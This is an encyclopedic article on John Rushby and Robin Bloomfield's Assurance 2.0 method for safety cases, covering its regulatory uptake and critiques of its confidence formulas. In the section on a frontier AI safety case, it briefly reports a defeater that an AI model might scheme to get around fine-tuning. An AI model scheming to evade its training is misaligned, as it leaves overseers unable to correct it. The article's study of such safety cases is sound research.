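# The influence and reception of John Rushby's assurance work

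## What Rushby and Bloomfield proposed

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some critical property such as safety or security. Engineers call it a safety case when its main claim is that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice developed in nuclear power, offshore oil and the process industries, where the case was at first a narrative about how a plant worked and how its designers had dealt with the hazards. Rushby recounts in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015) that as computers took over more of the control, an explicit, step-by-step argument, often drawn as a diagram, replaced the narrative.

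John Rushby is a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California, who has worked on tools for checking mathematical proofs about software and on the certification of aircraft. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, assessed software for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England and co-founded the consultancy Adelard. Adelard developed Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), one of the two common notations for assurance cases. Since 2020 Rushby and Bloomfield have published Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging such cases.

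### Arguments and checklists

The older way to certify a system is to comply with a standard. DO-178C, the guidelines for software in civil aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software, and people independent of the developers must confirm 33 of them. For progressively less critical software, the total falls to 69, 62 and then 26. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017), Rushby observes that committees chose these objectives, partly by carrying them over from earlier versions. The guidelines seem to be effective, but there is no good account of why, or of how the committees chose the objectives. Rushby noted in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013) that standards often specify only the evidence a developer must produce and leave the claims and the argument implicit.

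With an assurance case, developers have more freedom to choose their evidence, but they must say what it is evidence for and why it is enough. This makes it easier to certify a new kind of system, or to use a new technique on an old one. It also requires someone to judge the quality of the argument.

### When is an argument good enough?

Rushby worked on that question for several years before the collaboration on Assurance 2.0. In 2013 he distinguished two sources of doubt about a safety case. "Logic doubt" concerns the reasoning, and he thought automated proof software could largely remove it. "Epistemic doubt" concerns what people know about the system and its surroundings, and he wanted human reviewers to focus on it.

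By 2015 Rushby had built this division into the argument itself. Some steps go from evidence to a claim, and an assessor has to weigh them, since evidence seldom proves anything outright. The other steps go from claims to a further claim, and Rushby held that these should be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Many assurance cases instead use inductive steps, in which the premises only make the conclusion likely. Rushby argued that reviewers can check deductive steps one at a time, which matters because a large case is too big for anyone to take in whole. He also objected that an inductive step leaves a gap in the reasoning without indicating its size.

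To answer how long people should go on looking for gaps, Rushby turned to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Philosophers since Plato had equated knowledge with justified true belief. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, which began as a workshop talk in 2016, Rushby (2020) borrows a counterexample from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but she doesn't know that the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier.

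Alice's belief is true, and looking at a clock is ordinarily a good reason to hold it, but she would have been wrong if she had looked an hour later. A regulator in her position would have approved a safe system for reasons that would just as readily have led them to approve an unsafe one, and regulators have to decide before anyone finds out whether the system is safe.

Alice lacks an indefeasible belief, which is one justified so well that no credible new information would change the conclusion. Learning that the clock had stopped would have changed hers. Rushby drops the requirement that the belief be true, because only someone omniscient could apply it, and relies entirely on the justification. The task is then to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. He compares a defeater of an argument to a hazard in a system.

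He also distinguishes weak evidence from missing evidence. If developers have run too few tests, confidence falls gradually, and more tests will restore it. If they tested a different version of the software from the one in use, the tests have no value as evidence, however many they ran.

### The parts of an Assurance 2.0 case

In *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020; published in symposium proceedings in 2021), Bloomfield and Rushby turned the criterion into a method. They complained that people see assurance as a drag on innovation, an expensive extra that generally comes after the real work of design. They had also seen existing assurance cases work poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. They wanted assurance to start with the design and help steer it. They proposed more rigour, which they concede is counterintuitive. They argued that doubts have "nowhere to hide" when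 the steps are deductive, and that strict rules reduce the "bewilderment of choice" facing the writer of a case.

Much of the material was older. CAE dates from the 1990s, and Bloomfield and his colleague Kate Netkachova published the method's building blocks in 2014. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby say that several of the ideas are not new and claim credit for integrating them.

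A case consists of claims, which are precise statements in ordinary language, such as "the software contains no unreachable code". The top claim states the property at issue. Beneath each parent claim stand its subclaims, the premises offered for it, and so on down to evidence or declared assumptions. Earlier methods let writers connect these in any way that seemed sensible. The manifesto allows five kinds of step, or "blocks":

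- Concretion turns a general claim into a more precise one.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, for example a claim about a design with a claim about the program that implements it.
- Decomposition splits a claim over components, hazards or periods of time.
- Calculation works out a value in the parent claim from values in the subclaims.
- Evidence incorporation ties a claim to the evidence for it.

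The authors have since added a sixth block, for negation.

Each step normally carries a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the step from subclaims to parent claim is sound. Together, the sideclaim and subclaims must entail the parent claim. A decomposition, which argues from parts to whole, needs a sideclaim that the whole has the property if every part has it, because this does not hold for every property. A program raises no run-time errors if none of its components does, but an aeroplane can be unsafe even if its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe.

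When a step divides the argument by hazard, the sideclaim is that the list of hazards is complete. That claim needs its own evidence about the hazard analysis method, the method's past record and the diligence of the people who applied it. Doubt remains, but a reviewer can find it and weigh it. Some steps are hard to handle this way, and in the manifesto Rushby and Bloomfield ask for reasoning "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", with any remaining gap acknowledged. Early in a project, a writer can insert an unsupported sideclaim reading only "something missing here" as a reminder.

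Much of this reasoning recurs from one system to the next. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to write it down once as a "theory", a self-contained account of an assurance method or a type of subsystem, with the argument for why it works and the conditions for using it. A theory of static analysis, the automatic inspection of a program without running it, would explain which errors the analysis can exclude and why the tool can be trusted. Ideally somebody would certify the theory in advance, and the writer of a new case would only fill in the particulars. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want standards bodies to "deliver theories not guidelines". Clarissa/ASCE, a software tool that Bloomfield's and Rushby's organisations developed with Honeywell and the University of Texas at Dallas, can assemble parts of a case from a library of theories.

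Evidence enters a case in two steps. The first supports a claim about "something measured", such as that the tests exercised the code to a specified level of coverage. The second supports a claim about "something useful", such as that the program contains no unreachable code, and it needs a theory to connect the two. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger of treating these as one step with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force had counted bullet holes in planes returning from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. The count covered only planes that had come back, so it showed that a plane could survive heavy damage to the fuselage, not that the fuselage needed armour. Planes with heavy damage to the engine had not returned, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

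Anyone who doubts part of a case, whether its author or a reviewer, can attach a defeater to it. Until someone resolves the defeater, the claim it challenges and everything that depends on that claim count as unsupported. If the defeater is right, the developers must revise the case and perhaps the system. If it is wrong, they refute it with a further argument and can keep the exchange on record for later readers who have the same doubt. A refutation is often a defeater of the defeater. In an example that Rushby takes from philosophers, a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book, and Tom's mother says that he is away and has an identical twin. Her statement undermines the witness's account until it emerges that she has dementia and that there is no twin.

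All this is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. This is an obvious risk for people whose job is to argue for their own system. The manifesto also suggests that a different team might write a counter-case, a structured argument that a claim in the case is false or unjustified.

Some defeaters will remain unresolved. The developers may accept one as a residual doubt if they judge its risk negligible or manageable and justify that judgement. A doubt that poses a significant risk by itself does not qualify. Minor doubts do, but they can add up, so someone has to count them. For example, static analysis may leave questions that only a fallible human reviewer can settle, and ten of those might be acceptable where a hundred would not. An indefeasible case can thus contain doubts, provided that people have examined them and decided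 that they will not change the outcome.

### The order of assessment

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe assessment as a series of layers, starting with logic. The tool can check whether an argument is valid, which depends largely on its structure: the parts must connect, there must be a single top claim, and no branch may end in an unsupported claim. Human assessors judge soundness by reading the justification for each step and deciding whether the conclusion follows and whether the evidence is strong enough to serve as a premise. The second layer is challenge, in which they look for defeaters and check whether the case survives them.

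Rushby and Bloomfield quantify confidence only after that, defining it as an assessor's subjective probability that a claim is true. They regard this step as optional and mainly useful for comparing arguments and deciding where a less critical system can rely on cheaper evidence. They put it last because a calculation applied to an unchecked argument would have to detect bad reasoning as well as measure confidence, and they consider probability poorly suited to detecting bad reasoning. Their formulas for combining confidence across steps have changed since 2024, but they still put quantification last.

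### Weighing a test result

Numbers can also help earlier, when assessors weigh the evidence. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of a claim after reading the test results. That sounds impressive, but it says little about the tests if she was 98% sure beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use confirmation measures, which compare how expected the evidence is if the claim is true with how expected it is if the claim is false. One of these, due to the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, is

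log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where C is the claim and E the evidence. The measure is zero when the evidence is equally likely either way, and it rises as the evidence discriminates better in favour of the claim.

Rushby published an illustration in 2015 that he and Bloomfield reused ten years later. In it, C is the claim that a piece of software is correct and E is the fact that it passed its tests. The model allows for mistakes in the specification, the software and the test oracle, the means of deciding whether each test passed. The software and the oracle both derive from the specification, so one mistake there can make both wrong. In the published results, a correct system passes with probability 98.53% and an incorrect one with probability 33.07%. The ratio of these probabilities is about 3, and its natural logarithm is about 1.1.

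That is poor evidence, as a third of incorrect systems would pass. Much of the problem is that nobody has checked the quality of the oracle. An oracle is hard to assess directly, so Rushby and Bloomfield add a requirement that the specification be testable, much as DO-178C asks developers to ensure that they can verify each low-level requirement. The two probabilities then become 99.45% and 13.33%, which raises the ratio to about 7.5 and its logarithm to about 2.0. The probability that the software is correct, given that it passed, rises only from 99.49% to 99.85%, because the model's inputs made the software about 98.5% likely to be correct before testing. An assessor who looked only at that figure would hardly notice the improvement.

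The authors made up the input probabilities, which they describe as "plucked from the air". The published results do not quite follow from these inputs. The printed table gives an incorrect system at most a 30% chance of passing, so the published figure of 33.07% cannot be right. Recalculating from the printed inputs gives a ratio that rises from about 7 to about 13, so the point of the example still holds. Rushby advises using such exercises to sharpen judgement and to help choose what evidence to ask for. For most actual cases, he does not propose that assessors calculate the measures.

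## Use in certification and by regulators

A document can share ideas with Rushby and Bloomfield's work without being influenced by it. Every assurance case has claims and evidence, so a regulator can ask for those without knowing of Assurance 2.0. Use of CAE is a closer connection, but CAE comes from Adelard in the 1990s, not from Rushby. Only a mention by name links a document to Assurance 2.0 specifically. Who wrote the document also matters, because Britain's nuclear regulator has repeatedly hired Bloomfield's company.

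### Aircraft software

Rushby wrote about certification long before Assurance 2.0. In the 1990s he wrote reports for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check the design of software and hardware. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), he tried to recover the argument behind one part of DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software.

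Rushby chose the section on reviewing high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. He took its purpose to be establishing a single claim, that these requirements correctly represent what the wider aircraft system needs. To support this claim, developers must show that the software requirements leave out nothing the system needs and add nothing it doesn't. Rushby found objectives in DO-178C that match both subclaims, and five more whose purpose was less obvious.

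One of the five is that the requirements be verifiable. This does not directly support the main claim, because a verifiable requirement can still be wrong. Rushby suggested that verifiability supports confidence in the review, since people are more likely to judge a requirement correctly if they can check it.

The exercise had a practical use because DO-178C lets developers propose alternative methods if they explain how those methods will meet its objectives. That is hard when the guidelines contain no such explanation for their own methods. Rushby acknowledged that the existing approach had a very good record, with no serious airliner incident traced to faulty software, though some had been traced to faulty requirements. He was concerned that this record provides less evidence about new kinds of system and new methods of checking them.

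NASA paid for the original version through a contract with Boeing, and Rushby wrote it with three Boeing employees. Michael Holloway, NASA's technical representative on the project, had already reconstructed an assurance case for DO-178C as a whole, so the idea was not Rushby's alone. DO-178C dates from 2011, so it cannot have drawn on the 2015 report. The contract is good evidence that NASA was interested in assurance cases, but not that any authority changed its certification rules. It also came five years before Assurance 2.0.

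### The Clarissa tool

Clarissa, the software tool for Assurance 2.0 cases, came out of Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

The tool can check the meaning of a case's claims as well as its structure. A structurally complete case can still contradict itself. For example, one branch might assume that a backup sensor is always on, and another that it comes on only after a fault. Clarissa's developers use a language model to translate claims from ordinary language into logic, and then run logical checks on the translation. These checks depend on an accurate translation, so somebody still has to confirm that the logical version matches what the writer meant.

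Clarissa implements Assurance 2.0 in working software, but the organisations of Rushby and his co-authors helped to build it. Honeywell, which makes aircraft electronics, is the partner with the most obvious commercial interest in faster certification, but its part in a government research programme does not show that it has used Clarissa to certify a product.

### Advice to the UK nuclear regulator

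UK nuclear safety law mostly sets goals and leaves operators to decide how to meet them. An operator writes a safety case to show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses the case.

The clearest mention of Assurance 2.0 in a regulator's publications is in ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021). Adelard wrote this study, with Bloomfield as the first of five authors, to advise ONR on whether its rules were adequate for machine learning. Adelard judged ONR's general safety principles sound but thought the guidance on applying them needed improvement. For example, one of the principles is that designers should avoid complexity in safety systems, and Adelard inferred that a safety case for a machine-learning component should explain why something simpler could not do the same job.

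In earlier work on autonomous vehicles, Adelard had found that the outline of a case might look quite conventional, but the reasoning and evidence were difficult, such as how to judge a sensor that depends on machine learning. The 2021 report for ONR offers Assurance 2.0 as a response. It cites the manifesto and lists the main elements, including defeaters, counter-cases and confirmation measures. It also warns that these are only a framework. Engineers would still need specific methods for producing the evidence, such as ways to estimate a vehicle's reliability from limited road testing without optimistic assumptions.

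When ONR assesses computer-based safety systems, it looks for "production excellence", meaning high quality throughout development, and for "independent confidence-building measures", which are separate checks on the system. In one of its recommendations, Adelard suggested that ONR consider replacing this pair with a more detailed use of CAE and with arguments about specific properties of the system. The recommendation mentions CAE but not Assurance 2.0.

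Adelard returned to the subject in two further reports for ONR, which ONR presents on its web page *Artificial intelligence (AI)*. Adelard concluded in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) that nobody could yet show an AI component to be as reliable as conventional technology. A safety case would therefore have to show that the surrounding system can tolerate the component's failures, or detect them and recover in time. Adelard advised ONR to look at the whole system, including its human operators, before analysing the AI component. It also listed eleven topics for research, including the limits of testing and how operators can notice an AI system's mistakes.

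In the companion report, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), Adelard proposed that the industry agree on principles for AI, turn them into claims and subclaims, and then work out what evidence would support each one. It wanted the industry to start with systems that have at most limited control over a plant. It judged that the industry was still early in the first phase of the 2021 plan, which was supposed to take one or two years.

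The route map repeats the 2021 recommendation on CAE almost word for word and still describes production excellence and independent confidence-building measures as current regulatory practice, so ONR had apparently not made the change in five years. Neither of the 2026 reports lists a work on Assurance 2.0 in its bibliography, although the route map cites a 2007 paper that Bloomfield co-wrote on confidence in safety claims. Each report credits the other to four authors, and Bloomfield is not among them. The lack of citations to Assurance 2.0 may not mean much, since the reports are mainly about which research to do, not how to write a case. But without such citations, only the 2021 report, led by one of the method's inventors, is evidence that Assurance 2.0 reached the regulator.

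All three are commissioned research. They show what ONR paid to learn, and ONR is free to ignore the advice.

### The regulator's own trial

ONR staff used CAE in a project that ran from September 2025 to March 2026. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes how regulators and nuclear operators worked through two possible uses of machine learning before anyone sought permission for them. In one, software would inspect radiographs of welds for defects, and a human radiographer would check only a sample of its decisions. In the other, software would help characterise and sort radioactive waste.

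The participants wrote parts of mock assurance cases, using what ONR calls a "classic" CAE structure from nuclear safety cases. The mock cases made three main claims: that the system's requirements were well enough defined, that the system met them at the start, and that it would continue to meet them.

In the weld example, the developers' target was a 90% probability of detecting defects that need action, at 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. Showing that the software meets this target requires examples of bad welds, which are scarce because manufacturers produce few. Monitoring is also needed to show that the software will continue to meet the target, because a change in the incoming images could make the earlier test results irrelevant.

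ONR found no fundamental reason why either proposal would be incompatible with existing regulation. It stressed that this was not a formal regulatory position and that an independent team would assess any real application. The report lists Adelard's studies among its useful references but shows no sign that the participants used Assurance 2.0 to build their cases. Their example of a framework for assuring machine learning came from the University of York.

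Adelard says it wrote example cases for an earlier trial in 2023, but it is not among the partners ONR thanks in 2026. ONR set out the later project's achievements in CAE form, citing Adelard's website and a 2004 paper by Bloomfield and two colleagues. This is better evidence of independent use than the commissioned reports, because the regulator chose the notation for its own work. However, it shows the influence of CAE, and the paper ONR cites is 16 years older than the manifesto.

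### Cyber-security testing

CAE has also become part of a working assurance service at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which calls its method Principles Based Assurance. *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* (2022), by Duncan A, the NCSC's principal technical director for assurance, explained how it would work.

The NCSC starts with a set of published security principles and lists the claims that would be true of a product that fully met each one. A manufacturer adapts these claims to its product and can propose different ones if the product is new. Assessors then look for evidence that supports or rebuts each claim. If the evidence counts against a claim, or supports only part of it, they report a risk that the product has not been shown to manage and that the customer has to deal with. When an approved laboratory has independently checked the evidence, the NCSC certifies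 that the assessment followed the proper process.

In its document for cyber-resilience testing, the NCSC says that these sets of claims serve as a standard and that it derives them by "a claims-argument-evidence method". According to the NCSC's *Assuring technology*, a network of outside test facilities now uses Principles Based Assurance to assess internet-connected products. This is a more established use of CAE than ONR's mock cases.

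The NCSC's approach partly resembles Assurance 2.0. Assessors look for evidence against a claim as well as for it, and they report the doubts that remain. But Duncan A's article mentions neither Assurance 2.0 nor Adelard, and engineers were looking for contrary evidence long before either existed. Bloomfield and Rushby want the developer to justify accepting a remaining doubt, whereas the NCSC's approach can leave the customer to decide what to do about it.

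The service also faces a practical problem common to all detailed assurance cases, which is that someone has to update the case when the manufacturer changes the product. RISCS's *Assurance by Principle* (2024), a report from a UK research institute for cyber security, advises that if the NCSC required manufacturers to do this, it would probably discourage them from taking part at first, and that the question should be a priority for the longer term.

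### What practitioners use

Official documents contain little about engineers' daily work. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. The researchers, from the University of Victoria in Canada, used their own professional networks to recruit the interviewees, who had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. Nine had worked on cases in the car industry, six in defence and three in nuclear power.

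One researcher conducted all the interviews using a fixed list of questions. Two analysts then separately labelled each passage of the transcripts by topic and met to discuss their differences. Their average agreement on detailed labels rose from 57% before these discussions to 97% after. Because the analysts reached the higher figure by settling disagreements, it does not measure whether another team would have chosen the same labels.

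All 19 interviewees relied on review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had used defeaters or similar challenges, and nine had compared a case against a checklist. Five described going through an argument step by step to check whether the premises supported the conclusion, which is close to what Rushby asks reviewers to do. Most interviewees distrusted numerical confidence scores.

At most two of the 19 participants had applied Assurance 2.0. Diemert and colleagues withheld exact counts this low because people in such a small field might be identifiable. Only six participants had used CAE, compared with 15 who had used its main rival, Goal Structuring Notation.

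The popularity of defeaters is not evidence of Assurance 2.0's influence either. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had published a method based on them, eliminative argumentation, by 2015, and five interviewees had used its notation. One interviewee's team had written a safety case for every release of its product. When the team first tried a method of this kind, which the interviewee called "eliminative induction", it found about 25 problems it had previously missed, about a dozen of them hard to fix.

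The sample is too small to show how common any method is across the industry. It may understate use of Assurance 2.0, since 13 of the interviewees were in North America and only four were in the UK, where Adelard is based. The interviewers asked which methods people had used, so the count leaves out anyone who knew about Assurance 2.0 but had not tried it. Even so, four years after the manifesto, very few of these experienced practitioners had applied it.

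Their complaints suggest why a more demanding method might spread slowly. Thirteen said that assessing confidence takes extra work, and twelve said that the guidance was inadequate. Some who used defeaters did not know when to stop looking for more. Rushby had proposed indefeasibility partly to answer that question, but a team still has to judge whether any doubt it has not thought of could change the decision.

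## The dispute over deductive arguments and numerical confidence

Much of the criticism that applies to Assurance 2.0 is older than the method. It concerns two ideas that Bloomfield and Rushby adopted: that the steps of a safety argument should be deductive, and that assessors can calculate how confident to be in the argument's conclusion.

### Deduction and hidden doubt

Most reasoning about safety is inductive. Engineers test software a limited number of times and conclude that it will work in service, or deal with every hazard they know of and conclude that the system is safe. Anyone can make such an argument deductive by adding a premise. Passing its tests only suggests that a program is reliable, but with the added premise "any program that passes these tests is reliable", the conclusion must follow. The argument looks stricter, but it contains no new information about the program, and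 someone who doubted the original inference will doubt the new premise just as much.

The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the term "natural language deductivism" as a criticism of this style of argument, which she thought misrepresents the informal arguments people actually make. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, adopt the label "with pride". They reply that they are setting a standard for arguments about critical systems, where no credible new information should overturn the conclusion, rather than describing how people argue in general. Their standard is less demanding than mathematical proof, because the premises need only be "reasonable or plausible", and the conclusion is no more certain than the premises.

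In Bloomfield and Rushby's view, every inductive step contains an "anonymous doubt" because the writer has left out a premise that would make the step deductive. They do not claim that deductive form removes doubt, but stating the missing premise as a sideclaim gives reviewers something specific to challenge.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, for example, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) wrote part of a case for the claim that an AI developer could detect a new kind of cyber attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Detection would take at most one day, revising the safety case five, and shutdown one. Although these add up to seven days, the argument is deductive only with a sideclaim that the three activities follow one another without delay. A reviewer can then ask about time lost in between. Another sideclaim is that a successful test of the shutdown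 procedure represents real conditions. Barrett and colleagues attached to it the defeater that people might not follow the procedure under pressure.

This works only if the writer identifies the right condition. The evidence for a sideclaim is usually inductive too. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a sideclaim is logically just another premise. They keep it separate because the conditions on a step are often the main source of remaining doubt.

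In *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution In Search of a Problem?*, Graydon (2015) raised a more practical objection. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets a formal specification, but this does not show that formal logic improves an assurance argument, or improves it enough to justify the cost. It could even do harm by limiting the audience to people who can read formal logic. That worry applies less to Assurance 2.0, which states its claims in ordinary language and uses only very simple logic. Graydon proposed experiments to test whether stricter arguments help reviewers find more mistakes. A later survey, *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), still described the benefit of formality as unclear, citing Rushby on one side and Graydon on the other.

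### The NASA study

Graydon moved to NASA and studied numerical confidence with Michael Holloway, who had been NASA's technical representative on Rushby's DO-178C project. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), they examined 12 methods. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which model how the probability of one claim depends on others. Six used theories of evidence that distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim, and one used weighted averages.

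Most of the inventors had supported their method with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway argued that one good result cannot show that a method is trustworthy, but that a bad one can cast doubt on it. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could and then varied them. They stayed close to the originals, which made it harder for an inventor to reply that they had misused the method.

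One example, which Bloomfield and Rushby later re-examined, is an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. The argument also depends on the list of hazards being complete. With 85% confidence that the list was complete, the method gave 89.46% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.01%, the result fell only to 86.40%. An assessor using the method would therefore have been fairly confident that the system was safe even when almost certain that the list was incomplete.

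Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples to nine of the 12 methods. Bloomfield and Rushby overstated this finding in 2022 when they wrote that all 12 could give implausible results. Graydon and Holloway also found that only two of the methods had undergone any empirical assessment, and they knew of little evidence that practitioners would get trustworthy results from any of them. They wanted further validation, through controlled experiments or historical studies, before anyone used numbers from these methods to help approve a critical system.

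### The original formulas

Because Assurance 2.0 puts quantification last, Bloomfield and Rushby expected it to avoid many of these failures. In 2022 they offered two formulas. The first multiplies the confidences:

confidence in parent = confidence in sideclaim × confidence in subclaim 1 × … × confidence in subclaim n

This gives the probability that all the premises are true, if they are independent. The second formula adds the doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence:

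doubt in parent ≤ doubt in sideclaim + doubt in subclaim 1 + … + doubt in subclaim n

This formula holds even if the premises are related, because the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances of being false. It is therefore the more cautious formula. If those individual chances add up to more than 1, the formula gives a confidence of zero.

Both results shrink as a case grows. With three subclaims and a sideclaim at 99% each, confidence in the parent claim is about 96%. If four layers of such steps rest on 256 items at 99% each, multiplying the confidences gives less than 8% for the top claim, and summing the doubts gives zero.

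Bloomfield and Rushby recognized that a thorough case with more evidence could score worse than a thin one, and that the formulas gave low confidence in modern aircraft, which have an excellent safety record. They pointed out that aircraft control systems repeat their calculations many times a second and have redundant parts, so a small fault often does no harm. The formulas do not account for this. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust the results by hand and advised using them mainly for comparison.

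Some purposes need an absolute number, however. The same 2022 report describes a way to predict long-term reliability from confidence that a system has no critical faults, combined with a record of failure-free operation. The predictions are useful only if that initial confidence is above 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged that it might be hard to reach this level with their formulas, and they expected people to judge the case as a whole instead.

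### A trial on an AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues, from the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, chose Assurance 2.0 partly because its authors expected it to avoid the NASA criticism. Neither Bloomfield nor Rushby co-wrote the paper. Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for an inability argument, an argument that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a particular harm. The harm here was misuse for cyber attacks. Nobody can test a model for unknown kinds of attack, so the template also relies on monitoring and shutdown, and the seven-day claim belongs to that part.

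To illustrate the formulas, Barrett and colleagues assumed values that gave 48% confidence in detection, 81% in revision of the safety case and 56% in shutdown. The product is 21.8%, or about 20% with the sideclaim about delays included. The other formula adds the doubts of 52%, 19% and 44%, and gives zero because they total more than 100%.

They then worked backwards from a target of 95%. The fragment has seven components: three items of evidence, a sideclaim for each, and the sideclaim about delays. Under either formula, each component needs about 99.3% confidence, because a total doubt of 5% leaves about 0.7% for each of the seven. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult to achieve. One component, for example, depends on whether executives would take a system offline despite the cost. A complete case would have many more components and require still higher confidence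 in each.

Barrett and colleagues also looked for a better way to obtain the input probabilities, on which experts may disagree. In the Delphi method, experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. They replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, and gave them roles such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to instances whose estimates had varied less between rounds.

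Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. They then asked it about eight defeaters in the cyber template. It judged seven of them 62% to 73% likely to hold, and the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, 19% likely. Ten repeated runs gave similar answers.

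Repeatable estimates can still be inaccurate, because instances of one model share the same training and can make the same mistakes, whatever roles they play. The forecasting test is also limited evidence. A panel can be well calibrated by avoiding extreme probabilities, as this one did, without being good at predicting which events will happen. The defeaters had no known outcomes to check the answers against.

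Barrett and colleagues concluded that credible numbers were hard to obtain but that trying to produce them could improve a safety case. They still recommended techniques like those of Assurance 2.0.

### The 2025 revision

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either formula for general use, agreeing that the results were too low and depended too little on the actual argument. All subclaims have the same logical role, since each must be true, but a writer can offer several for different reasons. In the new method, the choice of formula depends on how the subclaims relate.

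Suppose developers use both testing and static analysis to show that a program contains no unreachable code. An assessor is 95% confident from the testing and 90% confident from the static analysis. If the two methods fail independently, the combined doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. The old product formula would have given 85.5%.

The 99.5% figure depends on a sideclaim that testing and static analysis are diverse and independent. If the assessor is 90% confident of that, the new method multiplies 99.5% by 90% and gives about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. But 89.5% is less than the 95% from testing alone, and favourable evidence from static analysis should not make the assessor less confident. The multiplication assumes that the claim has no support if the methods are not independent. Yet even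 if they overlap completely, Bloomfield and Rushby's own rule is to take the higher confidence, which is still 95%.

The choice of formula can matter more than the inputs. Here are five of the rules applied to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, leaving out any sideclaim:

| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Confidence in parent |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so assume the worst | Add the doubts | 55% |
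| Independent and all necessary | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Separate parts of the problem, equally important | Average the confidences | 85% |
| One covers everything the others cover | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Independent support for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The seven-day example is a chain in which each stage depends on the one before, so the correct calculation multiplies confidence in detection by confidence in revision given detection, and then by confidence in shutdown given both. Bloomfield and Rushby read the original estimates as these conditional confidences, so they conclude that the product is exact here and the answer is still 21.8%. The revision therefore does not remove the difficulty that Barrett and colleagues found. For more complicated dependencies, it recommends a belief network built for the particular argument.

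### Do the NASA counterexamples still apply?

Bloomfield and Rushby say that the new method withstands the NASA counterexamples. In one of these, an argument has 20 subclaims, 19 with high confidence and one with very low confidence. Many methods, including the new averaging rule, still give a high result. If 19 subclaims about separate hazards are at 95% and one is at 5%, the average is 90.5%. But the claim that the system is safe from all 20 hazards cannot be more probable than the weakest subclaim. The average is instead roughly the probability that the system copes with one of those hazards picked at random.

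Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors would never calculate the average, because they must first accept every subclaim as true and would surely reject one at 5%. That is reasonable for such an extreme case, but assessors might wrongly accept a subclaim at 60%. The average would then be about 93%, which would hide the weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the individual numbers to draw attention to weak subclaims. They also suggest keeping the old formulas as a warning, because these are more sensitive to a weak subclaim. But no formula can correct the mistake if assessors are 95% confident in a subclaim that is false.

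Graydon and Holloway also showed that an average can depend on how finely someone divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If the first is split into ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, since smaller bodies of evidence would each deserve less confidence. A better answer is that their method can weight each subclaim by its share of the risk. If the ten new subclaims share the weight of the original one, the average stays at 72.5%.

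Their reply about the hazard list is stronger. They treat the list's completeness as a sideclaim and multiply confidence in the combined subclaims by confidence in that sideclaim. If confidence in the subclaims is 90%, overall confidence is 76.5% when confidence in the list's completeness is 85%, 89.9% when it is 99.9%, and 0.009% when it is 0.01%. They would reject the last argument as unsound before calculating anything, but the formula's low result is still a sensible warning if the assessors fail to reject it.

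Bloomfield and Rushby also show how to allow for the possibility that an argument is wrong:

overall risk = P × risk if the argument is right + (1 − P) × risk without the argument

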